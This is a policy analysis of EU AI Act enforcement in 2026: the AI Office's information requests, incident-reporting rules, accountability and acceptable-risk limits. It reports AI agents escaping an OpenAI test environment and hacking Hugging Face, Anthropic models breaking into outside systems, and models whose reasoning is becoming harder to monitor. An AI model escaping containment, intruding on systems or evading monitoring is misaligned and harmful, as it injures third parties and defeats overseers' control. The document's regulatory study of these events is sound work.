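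The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whereas Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Borak (2026) was already reporting the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date is probably that of the announcement, since 29 August was a Saturday and Commissioner Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

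One set of requests dealt with copyright and training data, and the other with safety and security. Mondaq says the copyright set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama and Borak give 30 as the total for both sets, and the Commission has not named any recipients, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

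In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) quotes her summary of the safety questions, which covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. All three topics correspond to parts of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The public descriptions of the questions don't mention risk tiers or acceptance criteria. The AI Office may not have needed to ask about these, because it already has the signatories' Frameworks. It is also easier to check whether a company hired outside testers than whether its cyber tier is "appropriate".

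Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That requirement comes from the Code, not the Act. The difference hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, which signed the Code, but Meta did not sign and could argue that it may test its models itself if it does so well enough.

### How simple is a "simple request"?

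The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company does not have to answer a simple request, Mondaq explains, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The AI Office can also request information by formal decision, in which case incomplete answers can lead to a fine too.

The rules for models are stricter. Mondaq describes requests under Article 91, which covers models, as legally binding. A provider that ignores one, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks Article 55. The word "simple" therefore probably describes the form of the letter and does not affect the duty to answer. A company that ignored such a letter might still argue in court that the title had misled it, because "simple" means "voluntary" elsewhere in the AI Act.

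Nobody has had to test that argument. Virkkunen said on 9 November that all the companies had answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The AI Office was still analysing the replies eleven weeks after it sent the requests.

### What the Code required after the Hugging Face attack

The requests came after several incidents that summer. In the best known, in July, more than 700 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The agents, which are programs that pursue a task on their own, ran on two OpenAI models. The AI Office did not yet have its powers, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

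Commitment 9 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out how signatories should fulfil that duty. Each type of incident has its own deadline for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
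|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. Under Measure 9.2, the first report must describe what happened, when and to whom, which model was involved, and what the company has done about it. A company that doesn't yet know all of this has to say so in the report. The root cause analysis and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses, can come later. The chapter's preamble states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

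OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, and press coverage of it date the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If that was when it became aware of their involvement, Measure 9.3 gave it until 25 July to send the first report. If the incident was still unresolved, it then had to send updates at least every four weeks, with the first due no later than 22 August. The final report is due 60 days after the company resolves the incident by repairing the harm where possible and dealing with the systemic risks behind it. The company largely determines when those 60 days begin, because the Code does not require anyone else to confirm the resolution.

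The deadlines also have a weakness that matters particularly for autonomous agents, because they don't start until a company notices what its agents have done. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, which went back to April according to Anadolu Agency. If Anthropic discovered this only in late July, it could still have reported a break-in from April on time.

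Measure 9.1 is meant to limit this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report problems. These sources are less useful when a victim doesn't notice an attack, doesn't talk about it, or doesn't know that the intruder was an AI model.

### When did the Commission know?

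On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials didn't say when the companies had done so or whether they had sent the written report that Measure 9.3 requires, so their statement doesn't show whether OpenAI met the deadline.

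The MEP Brando Benifei gave a different account, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, as reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both accounts could be true if the companies informed the Commission in confidence and parliamentarians found out when the public did. The Code requires reports to the AI Office and national authorities, but not to Parliament or the public.

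In November, Virkkunen conceded part of Benifei's point. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases, which she did not identify, from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

The reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders can't check when they arrived, what the companies wrote about the causes, or whether either company had considered such an escape before it started the tests. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI had judged the risk of running these agents acceptable under its Framework and, if so, on what grounds.

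### The questions of November

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On Friday 6 November, the Office sent both companies further questions, this time specifically about the incidents.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October. There may have been earlier contact that month, but KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. Virkkunen's date is also more precise than the one from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

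The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Of the known questions, the one about risk assessment comes closest to acceptable risk. If a company concluded in June that it could safely let hundreds of agents practise hacking in a closed environment, and the agents then escaped in July, it has to explain whether it would reach the same conclusion again. The AI Office can ask that question without having its own limit on acceptable risk.

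The question about monitoring could affect many companies' conclusions at once. Developers often watch for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. If that reasoning becomes harder to read or less faithful to what the model does, the safeguard weakens even though the company hasn't changed it. Under the Code, the company would then have to reconsider any risk it had accepted because of that safeguard.

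### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The two companies may have a legal defence even if their precautions were inadequate. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the tests.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official offered a compromise in October. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they will apply if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

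The official's position has the advantage of leaving ordinary research alone, since a company can hardly claim that a break-in at another company was part of its own research. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 55 and the Commission's own guidelines, under which a provider's duties already cover a model's *development*. It would be odd if a provider had to assess the risks of development but the regulator could object only after something had escaped.

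It would also leave a large gap in the supervision of acceptable risk. The company would decide alone whether to run a dangerous test, and the Commission would get involved only if that decision turned out badly. Measure 4.2 of the Code does apply during development, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so the measure would help little if a court held that the Act doesn't cover the test.

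Another difficulty is that the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct in question, but a company could object that the power to fine did not yet exist in July. A fine for conduct since 2 August would be less open to this objection, which may be one reason the Commission asked how the companies had changed their practices.

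### Forty people and sixty experts

To judge the companies' answers, the AI Office needs people who understand how to test and contain such models. In June 2026, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

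The safety unit thus had about two-fifths of the 100 people that the Code's chairs had called for. The AI Office as a whole has 140 staff, but not all of them enforce the Act, because the office also promotes the use of AI. It is therefore less than 70% of the way to the chairs' target of 200 people for implementing the Act.

If only 5 to 15 providers had to follow the safety chapter, as the chairs assumed, a staff of 40 would have between three and eight people per provider. That is enough to read a Framework closely and ask good questions about it, but it seems too few to repeat a developer's tests on several new models a year, in fields as different as virology and hacking.

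The Commission can bring in outside experts for that work. The implementing act, in force since 10 August, lets it set up a standing list of evaluators through an open call, hire evaluators by public tender or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contract the expert had with an AI provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. This requirement is sensible, but it may count against many of the most experienced testers, because the developers are their main customers.

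The Commission may demand that such evaluators get any level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to the source code and the model's parameters. It may also require the company to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, since the company could use them to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used this power. In early December, the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

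The Scientific Panel held its first meeting before the end of July. It has 60 members, mostly academics, who serve for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, also helped write the Safety and Security chapter. They know well what its measures were meant to achieve, but they may be less inclined to conclude that the chapter itself is at fault.

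On 9 October, the Panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. In her speech there, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Panel's strongest power is to issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, which a simple majority of its members can approve. A third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information through a rapporteur, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission's page on the Panel, last updated on 5 November, lists the October meeting but no alert. The Commission already knew most of what an alert about the summer's incidents would have contained, but an alert would have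 strengthened the case for going straight to an evaluation of the models.

The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who is himself on the Panel's list of members. And it has opened three channels for outsiders, which The Brussels Times lists:

- a complaints tool for suspected infringements, which 高 says is open to any person or organisation;
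- a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models;
- a whistleblower tool for reporting alleged infringements in confidence.

The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel when they handed over the Code. It could be the most valuable of the three for judging acceptable risk, because an employee may know that colleagues changed a risk tier to fit a release date, or that a test went badly and was left out of the Model Report. The published accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries trace them to incidents the companies had disclosed themselves, and do not mention a complaint or a whistleblower.

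### An open letter and a possible investigation

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, published an open letter calling for full enforcement of the rules. MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The letter, which Uuk summarises, argues that systemic risk changed fundamentally during 2026, as the latest models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems attacked European computers. The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market.

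They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computation a company used or how its tests turned out. This is mostly right. The Code often requires outside evaluators, but the company normally appoints them. For an independent check, the AI Office would have to use its power to test models itself.

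The letter's proposal would make the AI Office's facts more reliable, but verification alone wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

The signatories addressed their letter to the European Council, which consists of the heads of state and government and doesn't enforce the Act. Uuk's summary mentions no reply from the Commission.

The Commission may nevertheless open formal proceedings soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that the Commission opened a similar investigation into X over its AI tool Grok in January 2026, though under the Digital Services Act.

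Formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before fining either company, the Commission would have to set out its preliminary findings, give the company at least 21 days to respond and, if asked, let it see the file. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a provisional finding and without waiting for proceedings. It has not announced any such measures.

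President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects an investigation to increase the tension.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopted that argument, it would formally question a signatory's judgment of a risk for the first time. It could do so without taking a position on the company's tiers, because it would only have to show that the company should have foreseen the escape and did not take adequate precautions.

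## Does the arrangement join expertise to accountability, or blur responsibility?

If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, they will have to defend a judgment about risk to an authority that can punish them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as this kind of relationship, in which an *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

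Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to test, because people often use the word as a synonym for openness or good behaviour. Under his definition, a company that publishes a safety report is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum can question it about the report. A drafting process with a thousand participants is consultation, because it comes before the decision and nobody has to justify the result to the participants afterwards. The definition requires only that consequences be possible, and they may be informal, such as a damaged reputation. The absence of fines so far therefore doesn't show that companies are unaccountable to the AI Office.

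### Four relationships

The table applies this test to the people and institutions that might have to answer for a level of risk.

| Who might answer to whom | Must they explain the decision? | Can the forum ask questions? | Can the forum judge it? | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signatory to the AI Office | Yes, in its Framework and Model Reports | Yes, and the company must answer | Yes, but without a common level of acceptable risk | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal of the model |
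| A signatory to the public | Only in summaries, and only in some cases | Yes, but the company need not answer | Informally | Bad publicity, lost customers |
| The Code's drafters to anyone | No | Only while they were drafting | The Commission and the AI Board judged the text | None for the drafters |
| The AI Office to Parliament and the courts | Yes, through the Commission | Yes | Parliament politically, the courts legally | Censure of the Commission, annulment of a decision |

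The relationship between a signatory and the AI Office has every element of accountability, but judgment is the weakest. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. The AI Office has detailed standards for a company's procedure but none for the risk limit it arrives at. If officials ask Alder, the hypothetical company with a cyber tier at 50%, whether that is low enough, they have to supply and defend their own standard.

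Officials also learn less from a Model Report than its length suggests. GovAI finds limited information about how companies monitor biological risks, report worrying findings to managers and respond to them. Companies also address programmes that give selected customers special access to a model less consistently. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Lena thinks this access is necessary but doesn't by itself make a company's choices visible.

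A signatory is barely accountable to the public for its decision to accept a risk. Bad publicity matters to a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but journalists usually have to criticise its decision without knowing where its risk tiers begin. Anyone can now complain to the AI Office, but the Office decides whether to question the company, and the person who complained may never learn the company's answer.

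The drafters owe nobody an explanation. After March 2025 they dropped the requirement to name an unacceptable risk tier and never had to say why. This seems a good example of what Bovens calls "orphaned decisions", which outlast the involvement of the people who made them. Punishing unpaid advisers for their advice would be unfair, and few people would volunteer on those terms. Normally the body that adopts the advice answers for it. But the Commission only certified that the Code covers the Act's obligations, and it says it cannot amend the text.

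The AI Office answers to Parliament through the Commission. MEPs can question the responsible commissioner or dismiss the entire Commission with a two-thirds majority, which is far too drastic for a dispute over a cyber tier. Some MEPs already criticise how the Commission enforces the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Axel Voss is dissatisfied with enforcement, including over companies' precautions against losing control of their models. But the Code doesn't give MEPs access to the Frameworks, and the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets. If Virkkunen told Parliament that the companies' tiers were strict enough, its members would mostly have to take her word for it.

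The courts provide a stronger check, but they are more likely to hear claims that the AI Office was too strict than claims that it was too lenient. A company can challenge an order to restrict its model. A hospital that thinks the AI Office should have restricted the model has a much harder case, because the Commission has discretion over when to act and EU law gives outsiders little standing to challenge a failure to act against someone else.

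The companies also have regular contact with the AI Office that other groups lack. The Office meets the signatories in the GPAI Signatory Taskforce, and it presented its restrictive position on marginal-risk clauses at the group's fourth meeting. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office didn't publish a report on the 17 July 2026 meeting until 3 August. The position shows that companies don't always get what they want from these meetings. Even so, outsiders learn about an interpretation only after the companies have had a chance to discuss it.

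### Who answers inside the company

In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for it. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands*. One solution is to hold the whole organisation to account, as the AI Act does by fining the provider regardless of which employee chose the risk tier. Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter adds rules on who is responsible inside the company.

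Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and suggests who should hold them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
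| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking on it, including through risk assessments | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

A company that adopts this structure, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. The presumption covers only this measure, not the AI Act. Smaller companies may use a simpler structure.

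The model resembles the "three lines of defence", which banks have long used to manage risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes how it could work at an AI developer. The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive. The risk managers are the second and the internal auditors the third, and both report to the board or one of its committees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses similar features to grade companies' policies, including a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

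Measure 8.1 bars the risk officer from running research or products, but doesn't specify whether that officer reports to the board or to a chief executive eager to release the model.

Suppose Birch's cyber tier starts at 60%, but its risk officer thinks it should start at 45%. The head of research is responsible for managing the risk, and may also be the person who most wants the model to succeed. The risk officer can object, and Measure 8.3 mentions the freedom to challenge decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture. But Commitment 8 doesn't give the officer a veto or specify who has to approve the tier. Birch must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, so the AI Office may learn of the objection if the description is candid.

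Measure 8.2 requires the company to give everyone with one of these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because the risk officer's team might need chips to test one model while the research team wants the same chips to train the next.

Employees who notice a problem may still hesitate to report it. Measure 8.3 lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as another sign of a healthy culture. But Soder and Prović point out that the final Code only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States, where most of the largest signatories are headquartered.

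On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published its study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study examines how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality, and compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

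A checklist could make companies easier to compare than their risk tiers do, because an official can establish whether a company has a risk committee much more easily than whether 60% is too high. But a study is not law, and it may not even count as the AI Office guidance that signatories have agreed to follow. A checklist also could not change the fact that Commitment 8 makes employees answer to the company's board. Board members generally owe their duties to the company, not to the people a cyber-attack would harm.

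### The case for letting companies decide

Supporters of the arrangement can make their case in three steps:

1. Companies know more than anyone else about their own models.
2. Written criteria turn that knowledge into claims that others can check.
3. Because the company sets its criteria in advance, it can't relax them when a release is due.

If all this is true, the AI Office benefits from the companies' expertise without having to trust them, and nobody outside the companies has to guess the right risk limit for a model they have never seen.

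The claim about knowledge is correct about the models. A company has the parameters, the training records and the logs of how customers use its product, and the AI Office's forty-odd safety staff could not reproduce all of that. But the danger also depends on how well electricity companies protect their networks and how many criminals want to attack them, and an AI developer has no special knowledge of either. The company also has a motive to be optimistic. CSET observes that it is easy to see how commercial interests could get in the way of caution.

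The public seems to trust neither companies nor regulators on their own. Soder and Prović cite American surveys in which 82% of voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves, and 63% thought government regulators don't understand new technologies well enough. Most people wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to help set standards. This is a good argument for having independent experts draft the Code, but those experts left the decision about acceptable risk to the executives.

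Written criteria make some claims easier to check. An official can verify that Birch's model scored 38%, that Birch added 15 points, and that the resulting 53% is below 60%. These checks show that Birch followed its rule, but they don't show whether the rule is safe enough.

Even a test score can depend on a judgment. Martino Lena gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document in which OpenAI describes the model and its tests. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a test of its abilities, the testers couldn't tell whether it could do the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes.

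The effect of such a choice can be large. If a model solves 12 of 40 exercises, fails 18 and refuses 10, its score could be

- 12 ÷ 40 = 30%, if refusals count as failures;
- 12 ÷ 30 = 40%, if the testers leave them out;
- 22 ÷ 40 = 55%, if refusals count as successes.

Without any added margin, Alder's model would be in its 50% tier only under the last method. OpenAI chose the most cautious method and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that nothing in the document shows that this choice was a judgment about which mistake would be worse, rather than a purely technical one.

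Her second example is harder to resolve with better documentation. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend. An official who confirmed every measurement in the report would still have to decide whether relying on alignment was good enough.

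The third step, CSET's argument, is weaker than it looks because a company may amend its Framework as long as it records the change and informs the AI Office. That record is an advantage over a company deciding in private the night before a launch, but it doesn't correct a risk tier that was too loose from the start.

Some evidence suggests that companies behave differently when the law makes them write their own plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 US states that had introduced such rules for toxic chemicals, mostly in the 1990s. Factories had to examine how they used these chemicals and plan how to reduce them, but could generally choose their own goals and methods. Among about 31,000 factories across the country, those under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than similar factories elsewhere and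 were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source.

This is an impressive result for laws that required no specific changes and set no pollution limits. But the effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the factories had made the cheapest improvements first. The factories also reported their own releases, and didn't have to report chemicals they used only in small amounts. Bennear later estimated that as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might come from factories that stopped reporting, rather than from lower pollution.

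The finding supports the Code's planning duties more than its approach to acceptable risk, because the states didn't ask factories to decide how much pollution their neighbours should accept. The effect of planning will also be harder to measure under the Code. Factories released chemicals every year, so Bennear could measure the change in pounds. If signatories' plans reduce the annual chance of a catastrophic cyber-attack from 2% to 1%, nobody will be able to see the difference in the record for decades.

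### The case against

The opposing argument starts from that last question. Suppose two officials agree that a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a cyber-attack that costs €10 billion, so that the average loss is

€10 billion ÷ 1,000 = €10 million a year

The two officials also agree that the model brings benefits worth €50 million a year. One would allow it because the benefits are five times the expected loss. The other would not, because the victims of the attack never agreed to the risk and most of the benefits go to other people. More tests of the model can't settle this, because the officials disagree about what makes a risk acceptable.

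*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes dividing decisions about acceptable risk between a public authority and engineers. The authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure, which the paper calls a normative act, and the engineers would then test whether a system stays below it. The Code assigns both tasks to the company that provides the model.

Value judgments also shaped the list of specified risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the list makes almost no reference to fundamental rights. The experts who drew it up were independent of the companies but, like them, unelected.

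As critics point out, no elected or public body has set the level of acceptable risk. But Parliament and the Council chose to leave the level open, and they kept Article 55 unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. Elected bodies often delegate decisions, and a legislature that knows little about a new technology may be wise to do so.

In Bovens's account of political accountability, voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials, and each answers to the one before. Under the Code, the delegation ends with a company that answers to the AI Office, but the legislature has not told the AI Office what level of acceptable risk to demand. Legislators can still change the law if they dislike the limits that result, but they would first have to find out what those limits are.

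### After a disaster

Suppose criminals use Birch's model to shut down hospital computers in three countries, and patients die. Birch points out that it followed the Code, which the Commission had found adequate. The Commission answers that it assessed only the text, and that Birch chose the 60% line. The drafters, who have since returned to other work, can say that they never recommended 60%. Parliament can point to the Commission's power to intervene. All of these statements are accurate, but the patients' families still cannot learn from them who was responsible for the level of risk.

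Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not it has signed the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) states that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". It also finds that only four of the twenty jurisdictions have binding provisions on assessing systemic risk, and that 46% of the risk assessment provisions it found give the task to a public authority. By that standard, the EU is unusually clear about who must assess and mitigate the risks.

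But a duty to mitigate a risk doesn't specify how much of it may remain. The Commission could probably fine Birch for hiding a bad test result, but it would struggle to prove negligence if Birch had followed every procedure and given plausible reasons for choosing 60%. The reply therefore works for procedural mistakes but is much weaker when a company chooses a bad level.

Victims could also sue. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Uuk told Jahangir that after the recent incidents, several MEPs, including Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, see gaps in the law because companies' experiments can harm people and businesses it does not fully protect. Virkkunen maintained at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough for the risks of autonomous agents.

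The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers software as well as physical goods, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't at fault. The families could therefore have a claim if a court treated the model as a defective product. The fact that criminals were involved would not in itself reduce Birch's liability.

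Birch's signature would be of limited use in such a case. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but no law required Birch to choose 60%. Birch's freedom to choose its own tier makes it hard for the Commission to fault that choice, but it also means Birch could not use this defence in court.

The families would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't offer the safety people were entitled to expect. A judge would then have to decide how much risk was acceptable, but only for one model and only after people had died. The hospitals might not be able to use the directive, since it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. They would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

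A claim against the Commission for supervising Birch too loosely would be even harder to win. EU courts award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and an authority with wide discretion rarely commits such a breach by delaying action.

### A code that gained legal backing

The EU has tried before to make a voluntary code more accountable by connecting it to a law. In 2018, Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation, which had no sanctions and few measurable commitments. An advisory group of journalists, fact-checkers and academics complained that it had no means of monitoring or enforcement. In 2020, the Commission found that platforms applied the code inconsistently, lacked shared definitions and reported too little for outsiders to measure its effect.

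A new version followed in June 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, but each company could choose which ones applied to it. Twitter left the code in May 2023, but that didn't free it from its duties under the Digital Services Act, which began a few months later.

Since 1 July 2025, the disinformation code has been an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Independent auditors must now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have made. This gives a specific body the job of questioning the platforms, which voluntary reporting had not done.

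But the platforms reduced their commitments shortly before the change took effect. Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had signed up to about 31% fewer measures than in 2022. Google, for example, declined to build fact-checks into its search results and YouTube. The stronger legal consequences may have made promises riskier, but the political climate had also changed. Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the new US administration was hostile to European rules on speech. The numbers alone don't show which mattered more.

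A signatory to the AI code's safety chapter can't pick among the measures in this way, because it has to follow them all. But it can achieve something similar by setting looser tiers, which outsiders would be less likely to notice. Because the platforms had published their lists, researchers could count the measures they dropped. The AI Act also has no counterpart to the annual audit. Under Measure 8.1, a company arranges external assurance "as appropriate". The Code often requires external evaluators, but they test the model rather than the company's compliance.

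### When the regulator draws the line

British safety law offers an example of an authority setting the level of acceptable risk itself. The inspector at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator did so in 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) uses the following limits for a person's annual risk of death.

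| Annual risk of death | How the regulator generally treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The middle row matters most in practice. An operator in that row must keep reducing the risk until the money, time or trouble needed for a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it brings. With a score of 53% after the margin, Birch has no obligation under its own Framework to add the safeguards that start at 60%. Under a rule like the British one, it would still have to add a cheap and effective filter.

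The limits for individuals would not suit AI, because a model can affect an entire continent. If each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants faced a 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of deaths would be

450,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 45,000 a year

The regulator has a separate criterion for large accidents that fits better. It considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same number of deaths to define severe harm, but it sets no comparable numerical limit on the likelihood of such an event.

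The authority's role also makes responsibility clearer. If people think 1 in 5,000 is too high, they know which body chose the number and can complain to the minister it answers to. An operator that exceeds the limit can't defend itself by saying it has a different attitude to risk. But the regulator doesn't treat the figures as rigid legal boundaries, and operators still produce most of the calculations.

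Those calculations are the main obstacle to copying the system. Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will have an accident because they have decades of records on how often valves leak and pumps fail. There are no such records for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A company might estimate the risk at 1 in 100,000 per year, an official might estimate it at 1 in 100, and both could give respectable reasons. A limit of 1 in 5,000 would then settle how much risk is acceptable, but not whether the company was allowed to release the model.

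Levy and Perl draw on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Testing alone could not demonstrate this, because establishing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Aviation engineers also rely on strict control over how they design and check each component, but developers train a large model rather than designing its behaviour piece by piece.

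Levy and Perl instead propose a statistical method that needs no knowledge of a model's inner workings. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, for which random variations in the input are a realistic test. But the method measures accidental failures, so it would help little against a criminal who searches for the one request that gets past a filter.

An authority could still set limits for something that companies can measure now. For example, it could choose a common set of hacking exercises and require specified safeguards for any model that scored 50% or more. The second draft's comparable scale and guidance from the AI Office might have done something similar. The score would be a crude substitute for a probability of harm, and officials would have to replace the exercises whenever models became too capable for them. But Alder and Birch would no longer decide the limit, and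 anyone who disagreed with it would know which authority to ask.
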